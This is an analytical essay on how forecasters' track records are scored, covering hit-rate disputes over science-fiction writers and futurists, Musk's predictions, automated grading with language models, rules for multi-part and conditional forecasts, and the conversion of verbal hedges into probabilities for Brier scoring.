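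Luu also disagrees with Karnofsky about near misses. He drops ambiguous outcomes but counts near misses as misses. Arb put both in one group, so we can't calculate the hit rate under Luu's rule from the published counts, but it must lie between the two hit rates in the table. For Asimov, that is between 35% and 44%.

Luu doesn't say how many inclusions he disputes, but it would take many to bring Asimov's 44% hit rate down to 10%, the highest rate Luu gives any of the futurists in his own review. If bad entries were only removed, 20 of Asimov's 23 hits would have to be among them. Luu says he would also mark quite a few of Arb's hits as wrong on a strict reading. That lowers the rate faster than removing them, but 18 of the 23 would still have to change. He accepts that the three writers still do significantly better than his futurists when near misses count against them.

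Karnofsky's verdict of "fine" depends on more than the hit rates. He says there is no clear quantitative benchmark, so one has to read the predictions and judge how hard they were. Asimov impressed him by predicting in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read from books. He found Clarke's hits less impressive, and many of Heinlein's either obvious, such as the prediction that there would be no time travel, or hard to interpret. Karnofsky also gives the writers credit for looking so far ahead, and he thinks they put in very little effort. He argues that if people who were mostly guessing off the cuff got nearly half of their non-obvious predictions right, more careful forecasts about AI deserve to be taken seriously.

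Luu replies that the careful forecasts may not be much better, because adding probabilities and calibration training doesn't help if the forecaster doesn't understand the subject. He also objects that Arb's own report calls the predictions "usually very vague", so their hit rate is weak evidence about forecasts as precise as Karnofsky's. This second objection seems stronger, because a vague claim can come true in many ways and Arb's difficulty scale doesn't measure vagueness directly. Still, the record is evidence against the view that predictions 30 years out are hopeless, which was most of what Karnofsky wanted to show.

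### The futurists on Wikipedia's list

Luu's own review started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so that he wasn't choosing the people himself. He excluded several of them straight away. He couldn't easily find any predictions by the artist Laurie Anderson apart from song lyrics that allegedly foretold the September 11 attacks, and the Stephen Hawking predictions he found were mostly too far in the future to grade. He also left out John Zerzan, who seemed to be calling for change instead of predicting it.

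Luu gives what he treats as a proper score to only three of the eight futurists he kept: 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku, 7% for Kurzweil and 10% for Patrick Dixon, a business writer. Most of Jacque Fresco's and Gerard O'Neill's predictions were for dates that haven't arrived, though Luu found none correct among those that had come due. Buckminster Fuller made too few predictions to rate. Toffler and John Naisbitt, who wrote *Megatrends*, were mostly too vague. The range of 3% to 10% therefore describes the futurists who were specific enough to be proved wrong. Luu says that Naisbitt's general picture of the future was closer to the truth than most of the others', but he can't compare it with their scores, because it is much easier to make a vague prediction sound right. A scorer who drops vague claims should at least report how many there were.

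Kaku's score also depends on very few claims. Luu read Kaku's 1997 book *Visions* to somewhere in the middle and left out quite a few statements that something "may" happen. He says Kaku's 3% score would be 6% if he gave full credit to one prediction he had marked half right, which implies that Kaku earned half a point from about 17 predictions. If Luu had included just five of the "may" statements and graded them right, as Arb did with "may well", Kaku would have scored 25%.

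Luu then picked a few accurate forecasters from memory for comparison, which he admits could introduce biases. The programmer Steve Yegge got 4.5 out of 9 for predictions he made in 2004. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his bets. Caplan's bets have very clear terms, but he chose which ones to accept, and Luu describes his strategy as taking the safe side against people with unrealistic opinions. In one bet he gave odds of 100 to 1. His perfect record is good evidence that he knows which bets to take, but weak evidence of how he would do on questions that somebody else picked.

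### Searching for Elon Musk's predictions

Collecting every statement may be impractical for someone who talks and posts constantly. For *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, an article on the reasoning website Clearer Thinking, Greenberg and M. searched Musk's posts on X for words such as "predict", "forecast" and "will". They also searched Google for interviews and news stories, and asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find as many predictions as possible without favouring correct or incorrect ones. They checked each result by hand.

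They kept a prediction only if it had a deadline that had passed. Without a deadline, they argue, a prediction can be true or not yet true, but never false. The deadline could be implicit. For example, when Musk said in 2012 that China's real estate crisis would explode and that "They can't hide it for much longer", they took him to mean soon. They also left out things that almost everyone would predict, and things Musk could easily make happen himself, such as a Tesla announcement on a particular day. Armstrong's volunteers were told to count trivial predictions, so Kurzweil could get credit for kinds of statements that Musk could not.

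Of the 43 remaining predictions, 7 (16%) came true on time. The largest group, about Tesla and cars, had 2 hits out of 17, and the next largest, about SpaceX, had 2 out of 10. The deadline rule had a limited effect on the result. The article lists seven predictions that were excluded because they had no deadline or were impossible to verify, including one that there would be no phones in the future, "just Neuralinks", the brain implants made by another of Musk's companies. Even if all seven had counted as hits, Musk's score would have been 14 out of 50, or 28%.

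Greenberg and M. worry more about what the search missed. Journalists might report Musk's failures and ignore his successes, which would make the failures easier to find. Greenberg and M. released a preliminary version to thousands of readers and asked for missing predictions, but the few changes that followed didn't alter the result meaningfully. Musk has said that he generally aims for dates with a 50% chance, so half of his predictions should come true early and half late. Even if the search missed no wrong predictions, it would have to have missed 29 correct ones for his share of correct predictions to reach 50%. Some bias seems likely, but this much would be surprising.

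A forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing a list in advance. The annual State of AI Report has included predictions since 2018, and its publisher counts 53% of the 59 graded so far as hits. The publisher is grading its own predictions, so the verdicts may be generous, but readers can check whether it has dropped any predictions from the list.

### Extraction by language models

Arb's project took about eight weeks, so repeating it for other people would be a lot of work. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, a trial for the forecasting organisation Sage, Spicer tested whether language models could find and grade the predictions instead. He first tried a New York Times article by Asimov, but OpenAI's system often blocked requests that contained the text. Spicer then switched to a Toronto Star article, which Asimov wrote in 1984 about life 35 years later, according to *Asimov's Predictions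 for 2019* (2019).

Spicer told the models to extract only predictions related to technology, to match Arb's rule. GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions in different runs on the same article, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable. The reasoning model o1 varied less, finding between 12 and 17, but that range can still change the hit rate considerably. If the same seven predictions came true in every run and the additional ones were all wrong, the hit rate would be 58% with 12 predictions and 41% with 17.

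In the run that Spicer considered representative, the model extracted 15 predictions and Arb had 14. All 15 matched something on Arb's list, but several matched the same entry, so they covered only 10 of Arb's 14. The four that the model missed were that fertility would fall towards replacement level, that governments would adopt policies to discourage births, that there would be a space station, and that people would return to the moon "in force". Spicer suspects that the model excluded the first two as not being about technology and merged the other two with similar predictions about space. If so, the model read the relevant passages but applied the rules about scope and splitting differently from Arb. The model gave 7 of the 10 matched predictions the same grade as Arb did.

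This was one short article full of fairly explicit predictions, and Spicer doubts the method would work as well on implied ones. The models are also old. Newer models still disagree with people about what to count, as the 2026 study of companies' IPO claims found with GPT-6 Luna. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) validates a language-model method for finding claims in political discussion on social media, but the method looks for claims of any kind, and most political claims aren't forecasts.

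When statements are easy to extract, evaluators may also be tempted to score people they expect to do badly. In the forum thread *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, where Sage asked for suggestions, one commenter admitted that they could name the AI critic Gary Marcus, but only because they disagreed with him and thought he would look bad. They also said they wouldn't present a cherry-picked comparison to a policymaker.

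A larger project from December 2025 uses no list of predictions. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes using GPT-5.1 Thinking to grade ten-year-old comments on the technology forum Hacker News. According to *HN Time Capsule* (2025), the model processed 30 articles from each day of December 2015, in 930 calls that cost about $60. It compared what people had said with what happened and graded each user for foresight.

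The project's *Hall of Fame* ranks users by their average grade. One A+ went to a comment that was "clear-eyed about Go's runtime complexity". This seems to be a sound technical opinion about the programming language in 2015, and it is hard to say what could have made it false. Another A+, which counts equally in the average, went to a real prediction, that Go would probably add a feature called generics. Because the project used one call per article, the model chose which remarks showed foresight in the same step as it looked up the outcomes. Extracting the claims first, in a separate step without web access, would be fairer, but the training data of a model trained on the intervening ten years would still include many of the outcomes.

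## Multi-part forecasts: one score or several

Many forecasts make several claims at once, some of which can be true while others are false. The four main rules for scoring these multi-part forecasts are to require every part to be true, require most parts to be true, score each part as a separate claim, or score only the central part.

Suppose a forecaster makes ten forecasts with four parts each, and 32 of the 40 parts come true. Scoring each part separately gives a hit rate of 80%. Under the other rules, the hit rate depends on how the eight false parts are distributed among the ten forecasts.

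| Where the false parts fall | Every part must hold | Most parts must hold | Each part scored | Central part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in each of eight forecasts | 20% | 100% | 80% | 20% to 100% |
| Two in each of four forecasts | 60% | 60% | 80% | 60% to 100% |
| Four in each of two forecasts | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

"Most" means more than half, so a forecast with two true parts out of four fails. If half were enough, the 60% in that column would become 100%. The ranges in the last column depend on how many of the false parts are central.

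In the top row, the same forecaster scores 20% or 100% depending on the scoring rule, even if everyone agrees about every fact. The forecaster nearly always got three parts right and one wrong, and only some rules count that as a success.

### What each rule rewards

Counting a forecast as correct only if every part is true penalises detail, because adding a part can only lower the chance that the whole forecast is true. If each part has an 80% chance and the parts are independent, a two-part forecast has a 64% chance of being entirely right, a four-part forecast 41%, and a ten-part forecast 11%. Forecasters can therefore improve their scores by leaving parts out. The penalty is especially large for long scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which links many claims about how advanced AI might develop. Fifty independent claims that are each 95% likely have only an 8% chance of all being true.

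Still, sometimes it matters whether the whole forecast came true. A company that plans around AI assistants being both cheap and reliable gains little if they are only cheap. This is also a reason to side with the strict graders, who required every part of a Kurzweil paragraph to be right, at least when the paragraph is meant as evidence for a theory that needs every part to be true.

Scoring each part separately preserves more information and can also make the grading more accurate. *CREDENCE* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, gives the example of a claim that a gene variant has two effects on nerve cells, including "delaying" the degeneration of some of them. A false version of the claim replaces "delaying" with "causing". The automatic grader accepted the false version when it judged the whole sentence, but caught the error when it judged three parts separately. A scorer can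 get this benefit under any of the rules by grading the parts first and then combining the grades.

Forecasters can raise the share of parts they get right by adding safe ones. *Core* (2024), a paper on measuring the factual accuracy of generated text, notes that a language model asked for a biography of Joe Biden can get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. In the same way, a forecaster who makes one bold, false prediction and nine safe ones that come true gets 90%. To prevent this, the paper counts only parts that are informative and unique. For forecasts, the scorer should decide which parts are informative before looking up the outcomes, as with difficulty ratings.

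Careless splitting can create safe parts even if the forecaster didn't add any. A rubric in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) keeps "James was born in 1998" whole rather than cutting it into two trivial claims, "James was born" and "1998 exists". Dates in forecasts need the same care. If a scorer separates the event from the date in "AI will write most software by 2027", the event has no deadline, so it can never be scored as false, and the date alone predicts nothing.

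Some parts also stop making sense outside their passage. One of Kurzweil's statements about 2019 begins "The issue is complicated by", followed by a remark about employees spending more of their time learning. In the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong's call for volunteers, a reader asked what Kurzweil was talking about. Neighbouring statements can supply the context, but grading each statement independently of them can also count one mistake twice. Armstrong illustrates that rule in *Assessing Kurzweil* with an invented forecast of a terrorist attack on a given day, followed by the sentence "4006 people will be killed in it". If there is no attack, both statements are wrong and the forecaster loses two points.

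There is no standard way to split a sentence into parts. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared several language-model methods on a sentence about the mathematician John Nash, and all but one of them left his bachelor's and master's degrees in one part. The paper suggests that the examples in a model's prompt influence the splitting more than the instructions do, so a codebook should probably include worked examples. The paper also warns about parts that repeat earlier information and add a little more each time. If a scorer splits a forecast into "A", "A and B", "A and B and C" and "A and B and C and D", a false A makes all four parts false, but a false D makes only the last part false.

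It is unclear whether splitting helps overall, even in fact-checking, where researchers have studied it most. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the evidence as mixed, because splitting can improve accuracy but also introduces noise. The survey found no criterion in the literature that guarantees splitting preserves a claim's truth. It also warns that a split can keep what a sentence literally says but lose what it implies. For example, Kurzweil's remark about conventional local roads reads as a limit on his prediction of intelligent roads, but it became an easy hit once Armstrong split it off.

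The rule that most parts must hold is more lenient on small errors, but safe parts can undermine it too. A forecaster who adds two safe claims to a bold one passes even if the bold one is wrong. The threshold is also awkward for two-part forecasts, which fail on a single error because one out of two isn't most, while three-part forecasts can pass with one error.

Scoring only the central part of a forecast makes padding useless and stops a minor error from ruining a good forecast's score. But someone has to decide which part is central, and a scorer who already knows the outcome can favor or penalize the forecaster by choosing a part that came true or one that didn't. In the top row of the table, this choice alone could move the score from 20% to 100%. The scorer should choose the central part from the text before checking any outcomes, preferably with a second person choosing independently.

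### Linked parts and equal weights

Counting parts also gives more weight to forecasters' longest passages. Five students at Hamilton College ran into this when they graded 26 American pundits and politicians on predictions made around the 2008 election. Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, in *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, gave each person a score from −10 to 10:

$$10 \times \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{right} + \text{wrong} + \text{hedged}}$$

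The New York Times columnist David Brooks had 13 predictions right, 2 wrong and 4 hedged, for a score of 5.8. (The study's text gives his total as 29 predictions, but these counts add up to 19.) Seven of his correct predictions came from one article about financial regulation, and the students admit that some were easy, such as that there would be oversight of the economy. Counting the article as one correct forecast would leave him with 7 right and lower his score to 3.8, which would move him from the group the study calls "the good" (scores above 5) to "the bad".

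Repeated predictions have a similar effect. Hank Paulson, then the US Treasury secretary, scored 5.5 with 16 right, 4 wrong and 2 hedged, but many of his predictions expressed the same sentiment. Removing three repeated correct predictions would lower his score to 4.7. The students recorded whether each prediction was a repeat, so they could have reported the scores with and without repeats.

One solution is to weight every forecast equally, as with the columnist's two sentences. If forecast $i$ has $k_i$ parts, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 when part $j$ is true and 0 when it is false, the weighted hit rate over $N$ forecasts is

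$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{j=1}^{k_i}v_{ij}.$$

If a forecaster makes nine single-part forecasts, all false, and one forecast with eleven parts, all true, counting parts gives a hit rate of 11 out of 20, or 55%, while the weighted hit rate is 10%. Weighting limits each forecast to one forecast's worth of credit, but forecasters still have an incentive to add safe parts. When every forecast has the same number of parts, as in the table above, both methods give the same hit rate.

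Even with equal weights, linked parts provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose a forecaster predicts faster laptops, faster phones and faster supercomputers, all because chips will improve. If chip progress stalls, all three predictions will probably fail. For $n$ parts in groups of $k$, with an average correlation $\rho$ between the parts of a group, the equivalent number of independent parts is roughly

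$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

Forty parts in groups of four are equivalent to 16 independent parts if the correlation within each group is 0.5, and to ten if it is 1. The bottom row of the table is the second case, because each forecast there is either entirely true or entirely false. The 80% is the same, but it is much weaker evidence that the forecaster would do as well again. Predictions in different sentences or articles can also be correlated, so it may make sense to group them by the trend or event they depend on.

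### "Or", "if" and "because"

So far, the parts have been joined by "and". Other connecting words need different treatment.

A forecast of "A or B" is true if at least one of them happens, so the scorer should give it a single score. If a columnist predicts that companies will automate clerical jobs or move them abroad, and companies only automate them, the forecast is right. Scoring the halves separately would give it 50%. Adding an alternative with "or" makes a forecast safer, while adding a part with "and" makes it riskier. Senator Chuck Schumer, who got 11 out of 13 right in the Hamilton study, sometimes predicted that the 2008 Democratic primary would have a clear winner by a set date, without saying that Hillary Clinton would win. That should count as a hit, but a much less impressive one than correctly naming the winner, because it would have been true whoever won.

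Scorers usually void a forecast of the form "if A then B" when A doesn't happen. Donaldson and colleagues voided a prediction by the columnist Kathleen Parker that began "If Palin were to become President". That left her with six testable predictions, one more than the minimum for inclusion. A scorer who starts with 40 conditional forecasts, each with a 25% chance that its condition comes true, can expect to score about ten. If they all depend on the same election result, the scorer may have to void all 40.

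Voiding doesn't stop the Brier score from rewarding honesty. Suppose A has probability $a$, and B has probability $q$ if A happens. A forecaster who reports $f$ for the conditional has an expected score of

$$a\left[q(1-f)^2+(1-q)f^2\right].$$

The bracket is the usual expected Brier score, and the factor $a$ doesn't change which report is best, so the forecaster should still report $q$. (This assumes that they can't influence whether A happens.)

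Rewriting the lost forecasts as either-or statements would allow them to be scored, but it can change both their results and their difficulty. Before the 2012 US election, "If Mitt Romney loses the Republican primary, Barack Obama will win the presidency" was logically almost the same as "Either Romney or Obama will win the presidency." Romney won the primary, which makes the original forecast void and the rewritten one true. If Romney had a 25% chance of losing the primary, and Obama had a 60% chance of winning in that case, the either-or version had a 90% chance of being true, since $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.9$. Most of that 90% comes from Romney's chance of winning the primary, which the original forecast did not try to predict.

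The Hamilton students found that conditional predictions were somewhat more likely to be wrong, and suggested that "double-barreled" forecasts are harder because the condition has to come true first. That can't explain the result, because they had already removed the forecasts whose conditions failed, leaving only the second half in doubt. Perhaps pundits use "if" when they discuss less familiar situations, but the students didn't test this.

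Many forecasts about AI are conditional. Armstrong and Sotala give the example that if people build a human-level AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run, it will cause mass unemployment. They treat a plan as a conditional forecast that someone who carries it out will succeed. Their example is building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer. Nobody can score the plan until someone tries it, and if the attempt fails, its supporters can say that the team didn't follow the plan properly. The codebook should therefore define what counts as a proper attempt.

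When a forecast takes the form "B because of A", the scorer should grade the outcome and the explanation separately, because B can happen for another reason. Suppose a columnist predicts that offices will employ fewer clerks because of AI assistants, and the number of clerks falls mainly because of a recession. The columnist got the outcome right and the explanation wrong. Luu gave the futurist Patrick Dixon a score of 10%, crediting correct outcomes even when the mechanism was wrong. Several of the futurists Luu graded would have scored lower under a stricter rule.

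Outcomes are usually easier to check than causes. Employment figures show whether there are fewer clerks, but attributing the fall to AI requires an estimate of how many clerks there would have been without AI. When nobody has a credible estimate, it is better to score only the outcome and leave the cause unresolved than to assume the forecaster was right about both.

### Checking the whole against the parts

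When a forecaster gives probabilities for the parts and for the whole, a scorer can check whether they fit together before anything has happened. For two parts, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* uses the bounds

$$\max(P(A)+P(B)-1,\,0) \le P(A \text{ and } B) \le \min(P(A),P(B)).$$

If a forecaster gives A 70% and B 60%, the probability that both happen must be between 30% and 60%. It can't be 65%, for example, because A and B can't both happen more often than B does. If the forecaster gives a 50% chance that both happen, they must think B is more likely if A happens, because the figure would be 42% if A and B were independent. By the product rule, $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$, so their probability of B given A is $0.5/0.7$, or about 71%.

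The same reasoning explains the lowest and highest scores in the "every part must hold" column of the table at the start. With four parts at 80% each, the chance that all of them hold is at least $4 \times 0.8 - 3 = 0.2$ and at most 0.8.

A single "probably" can cover a sentence that makes two predictions. If the scorer reads it as 80% for each prediction and the two are independent, the probability that both come true is 64%. Giving the whole sentence 80% as well assumes that the predictions always succeed or fail together. If one fails, the Brier score for the whole sentence is 0.64 if it was given 80%, but 0.41 if it was given 64%.

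AI forecasts don't always pass these checks. In *Consistency Checks*, OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, clearly broke the bounds for "A and B" in about a quarter of cases. It broke the product rule in 41% of the tests based on questions from forecasting platforms and 66% of those based on news articles. Models in the study that broke the product rule more badly also tended to have worse Brier scores. But consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. Someone who gives 50% to A, to B and to both together passes the bounds without knowing anything about either. Adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy some of the study's other rules didn't reliably improve its accuracy.

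### Matching the rule to the question

The best rule depends on what the scorer wants to know about the forecaster.

| Question | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Could someone have relied on the whole forecast? | Every part must hold |
| How often are the forecaster's specific statements right, and on which subjects? | Score each informative part, with equal weight for each forecast |
| Did the forecaster get the main thing right? | Central part only, chosen before checking outcomes |
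| Does the forecaster understand why things happen? | Outcome and cause must both hold |

The third rule is also the fairest way to compare a forecaster who writes one-line predictions with one who writes detailed scenarios, because each forecast then counts as one claim. Requiring most parts to hold is harder to justify, because it hides which part failed and it is difficult to think of a question for which it is the best rule.

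Whichever rule scorers prefer, they should publish the grade for each part and mark which part they consider central. Readers can then calculate the score under any of the four rules. If scorers publish only a single verdict on each forecast, readers can't work out the grades for its parts.

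## Hedged forecasts: turning words into probabilities

Many claims express doubt without giving a number, saying that something is "likely", "may" happen or has "a fair chance". A scorer can drop these claims, or ignore the doubt and count a hit whenever the outcome the forecaster favoured happens. A scorer can also turn the words into probabilities by using a fixed table or by asking independent readers what probability the text implies.

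Suppose a forecaster calls ten events "likely" and seven of them happen. The hit rate is 70% whatever "likely" means, but the Brier score depends on the probability $f$ that the scorer assigns to the word. If $h$ is the share of the events that happened, the score is $(f-h)^2+h(1-h)$, by the same algebra that shows that the Brier score is proper.

The term $h(1-h)$ is 0.21 here, whatever probability the scorer assigns to the word. That choice affects only $(f-h)^2$, which is small unless the assigned probability is far from 70%.

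| "Likely" read as | Hit rate | Brier score | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 70% | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.34 |

At 0.9 the forecaster does no better than someone who gives everything 50%. The mean absolute error, which averages the gaps without squaring them, is best in that same row. It isn't a proper scoring rule, and when most of the events happen, it keeps improving as the assigned probability moves toward 1. So a scorer who chose the reading and the measure after seeing the outcomes could make the same ten sentences look good or bad.

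The choice of probability for "likely" matters more when the forecaster does badly. If only three of the ten events happen, the Brier score is 0.30 when "likely" is read as 0.6 and 0.57 when it is read as 0.9.

### How far readers disagree

The best-known evidence that people read these words differently comes from Sherman Kent, a historian who helped to found American intelligence analysis. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalled an official estimate from 1951 that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65:35 in favour, but a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

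More ordinary words have the same problem. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) cites a 1983 study in which people read "likely" as anything from 0.3 to 0.8. Over that range, the Brier score for the ten "likely" statements runs from 0.21 to 0.37.

"Fair chance" may be worse, because people don't agree on which side of 50% it falls. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but their written report to President Kennedy said that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, said they had expected people to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

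Asking forecasters afterwards what they meant is unlikely to help. Lehner and colleagues expect hindsight to distort the answer, so that a forecaster remembers "fair chance" as a high probability if the event happened and a low one if it didn't. They base this on research on memory and didn't test it themselves. Even a modest distortion would matter. A forecaster who meant 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. If they remember it as 70% when the event happened and 30% when it didn't, their score improves to 0.09 either way, and they look like a good forecaster even though they didn't know which outcome was more likely.

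Many forecasters still prefer words to numbers. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, notes that people find words easier and more natural, and that analysts worry that numbers will mislead readers. That worry is reasonable when a number is only a rough guess, but readers who see a vague word will usually guess a number anyway.

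### Claims that something "could" happen

Like the "may" statements that Luu drops, a forecast that something "could" or "might" happen can't be wrong, because an event that doesn't happen may still have been possible. Forecasters also use several of these words together. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) made up a passage to resemble real intelligence reports. No course of events would contradict the passage, which says that analysts "cannot rule out" that one group "might seek to" confront another's militia, which "could prompt" violence.

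Giving these claims 50% looks more generous than dropping them but achieves little, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Dropping forecasts that say "likely" along with those that say "could" is a mistake, since "likely" at least favours one side. It may also remove the better forecasters' work. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) studied 55,099 forecasts from the website Good Judgment Open, where people give a probability and can explain it. The 500 most accurate forecasters made more uncertain statements in their explanations than the 500 least accurate. Phrases such as "it is likely" and "it seems unlikely" were signs of a good forecaster, while "there will be" and "will continue to" were signs of a bad one. These forecasters were justifying a number they had already given, so columnists may differ. But a scorer who keeps only confident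 claims could easily end up with a sample of a forecaster's worst forecasts.

### Ignoring the degree of confidence

Donaldson and colleagues, the Hamilton College students who graded American pundits, recorded how confident each prediction was. They built a dictionary of predictive words and rated each from 1 (no chance of happening) to 5 (will absolutely happen), with 3 for a hedge. When they came across a new word, each student rated it and they used the average. They removed "would" from the dictionary because pundits rarely used it to predict anything.

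The ranking left out most of this information. It used only the numbers of right, wrong and hedged predictions, so a 4 counted the same as a 5. The students acknowledged that this could be criticized but thought the direction was accurate enough. They used the full ratings in other parts of their analysis.

Suppose one pundit says that ten things "will" happen, another says they are "likely" to, and seven of them happen. Both pundits score 4.0 on the study's scale from −10 to 10. If "will" (coded 5) means 100% and "likely" (coded 4) means 75%, their Brier scores are 0.30 and 0.21. A reader who relied on the first pundit's certainty would have been badly surprised three times, but the study's ranking doesn't reflect this.

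The students also calculated the distance between each confidence rating and the outcome, which they coded as 5 if the event happened and 1 if it didn't. The pundit who said "will" has an average distance of 1.2, which is better than the 1.6 for the pundit who said "likely". Like the mean absolute error, this measure rewards exaggeration, because the more extreme forecast scores better as long as most of the events happen.

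Hedges had a surprisingly large effect on the results. They counted towards the total number of predictions, so they pulled a good pundit's score towards zero. Kathleen Parker had four predictions right, none wrong and two hedged, for a score of 6.7. Without the hedges, she would have scored a perfect 10 and overtaken the top-ranked Paul Krugman, who got 15 predictions right but would have scored 8.75.

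Hedges also affected the study's headline result. Donaldson and colleagues recorded 472 predictions, and Hamilton College's *Pundits as accurate as coin toss according to study* reported that most of the pundits did no better than someone flipping a coin. The test compared each person's correct predictions with their total, including hedges, so a hedge had the same effect as a miss, even though a coin toss has no equivalent of a hedge. Eugene Robinson had 7 right, 1 wrong and 3 hedged, and the study put the probability of getting exactly 7 out of 11 by coin toss at 16%. Leaving out his hedges makes it 7 out of 8, which has a probability of 3%. The same change lowers David Brooks's figure from 5.2% to 0.3%. Both would then have fallen below the study's 5% threshold.

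### Translating words with a table

Kent's remedy was a table in which "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "chances about even" about 50%, with a margin around each. Intelligence agencies now have official tables, but the tables don't all agree. Friedman and colleagues used two US versions, one where "almost certain" covers 86% to 100% and one where it covers 95% to 99%. Using the midpoints, 93% and 97%, gives an "almost certain" forecast that fails a score of 0.86 with the first table and 0.94 with the second. This difference is small compared with the spread among Kent's colleagues.

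A table that translates words into probabilities works best if it matches how readers already use the words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built one for climate science by looking for the probability ranges that communicators and readers would agree on most. They found it more effective than the table that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses in its reports.

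The most impressive record for worded forecasts comes from an organisation that converted its own words into numbers. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts in the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit, who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The unit's internal drafts used a nine-step scale, with a number out of ten beside the words, such as "very unlikely [1/10]" or "almost certain [9/10]". The finished reports left the numbers out.

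The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and the Brier score was 0.074. Mandel and Barnes split the score into three parts,

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{VI} - \text{DI} + \text{CI},$$

which came to 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016. VI is what a forecaster would score by always giving the overall frequency of the events. DI measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. CI is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often such events occurred, so it measures calibration.

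This split shows how much the conversion from words to numbers can matter. If a scorer gives each step on the scale a different number but leaves the forecasts in the same groups, only CI changes. The best possible conversion table would have brought CI to zero and the Brier score from 0.074 to 0.058, a small improvement. A bad table could worsen the score by more than that. The analysts were underconfident, so reading their words as milder than they meant would have made the calibration worse.

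Mandel and Barnes tried one other conversion, which made the numbers more extreme, for example by turning 7.5 out of ten into 9, and 9 into 10. The typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. That result is close to a best case, because they chose the new numbers after seeing how the forecasts had turned out. They advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the adjustment.

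The main results exclude about 16% of the analysts' unconditional forecasts, which used words such as "could" or "might" and had no numerical probability. When Mandel and Barnes assigned these a probability of 50% and included them, the Brier score rose to 0.097. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever the outcome, so the increase reflects only how often the analysts used such words, not their judgement. In a separate test, Mandel and Barnes gave partial credit to the forecasts with unclear outcomes and included them, and the score rose to 0.090.

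A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), started with 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 could be coded. These were again well calibrated but underconfident.

It is harder to say whether the Canadians were better than other experts. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, who had asked political experts for numerical probabilities. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, warned that the two results may not be comparable. The two groups answered different questions. The Canadian figure is also based on the probabilities the analysts meant, which a minister who read only the words may have understood differently.

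### What coarse categories cost

Even if everyone agrees on the table, a word covers a range of probabilities. Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy this loses, using 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in the Good Judgment Project, the team of volunteers that Tetlock and Mellers entered in the IARPA tournament. The volunteers had given percentages, so Friedman and colleagues divided the percentage scale into bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin and recalculated the Brier scores. They used seven bins to represent an official list of words, three for "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and two for phrases like "we assess", which imply only that something is more likely than not.

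The table shows how much the average Brier score worsened.

| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Current official seven terms | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

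The superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their median loss with two bins was 142%. Their losses look so large because their scores on many questions were close to zero. For example, a 2% forecast for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. With two bins, the forecast becomes 25% and scores 0.0625, which is 156 times as much but still a good score.

Rounding superforecasters' forecasts to the current official terms hurt their scores much less than rounding to seven equal bins, because the official terms keep narrow categories near 0 and 100%, where superforecasters made some of their most useful distinctions. Ordinary forecasters didn't benefit from precision there in the same way. On the median question, rounding their most extreme forecasts to equal bins improved their scores by 0.5%, presumably because some of these forecasters had been too sure.

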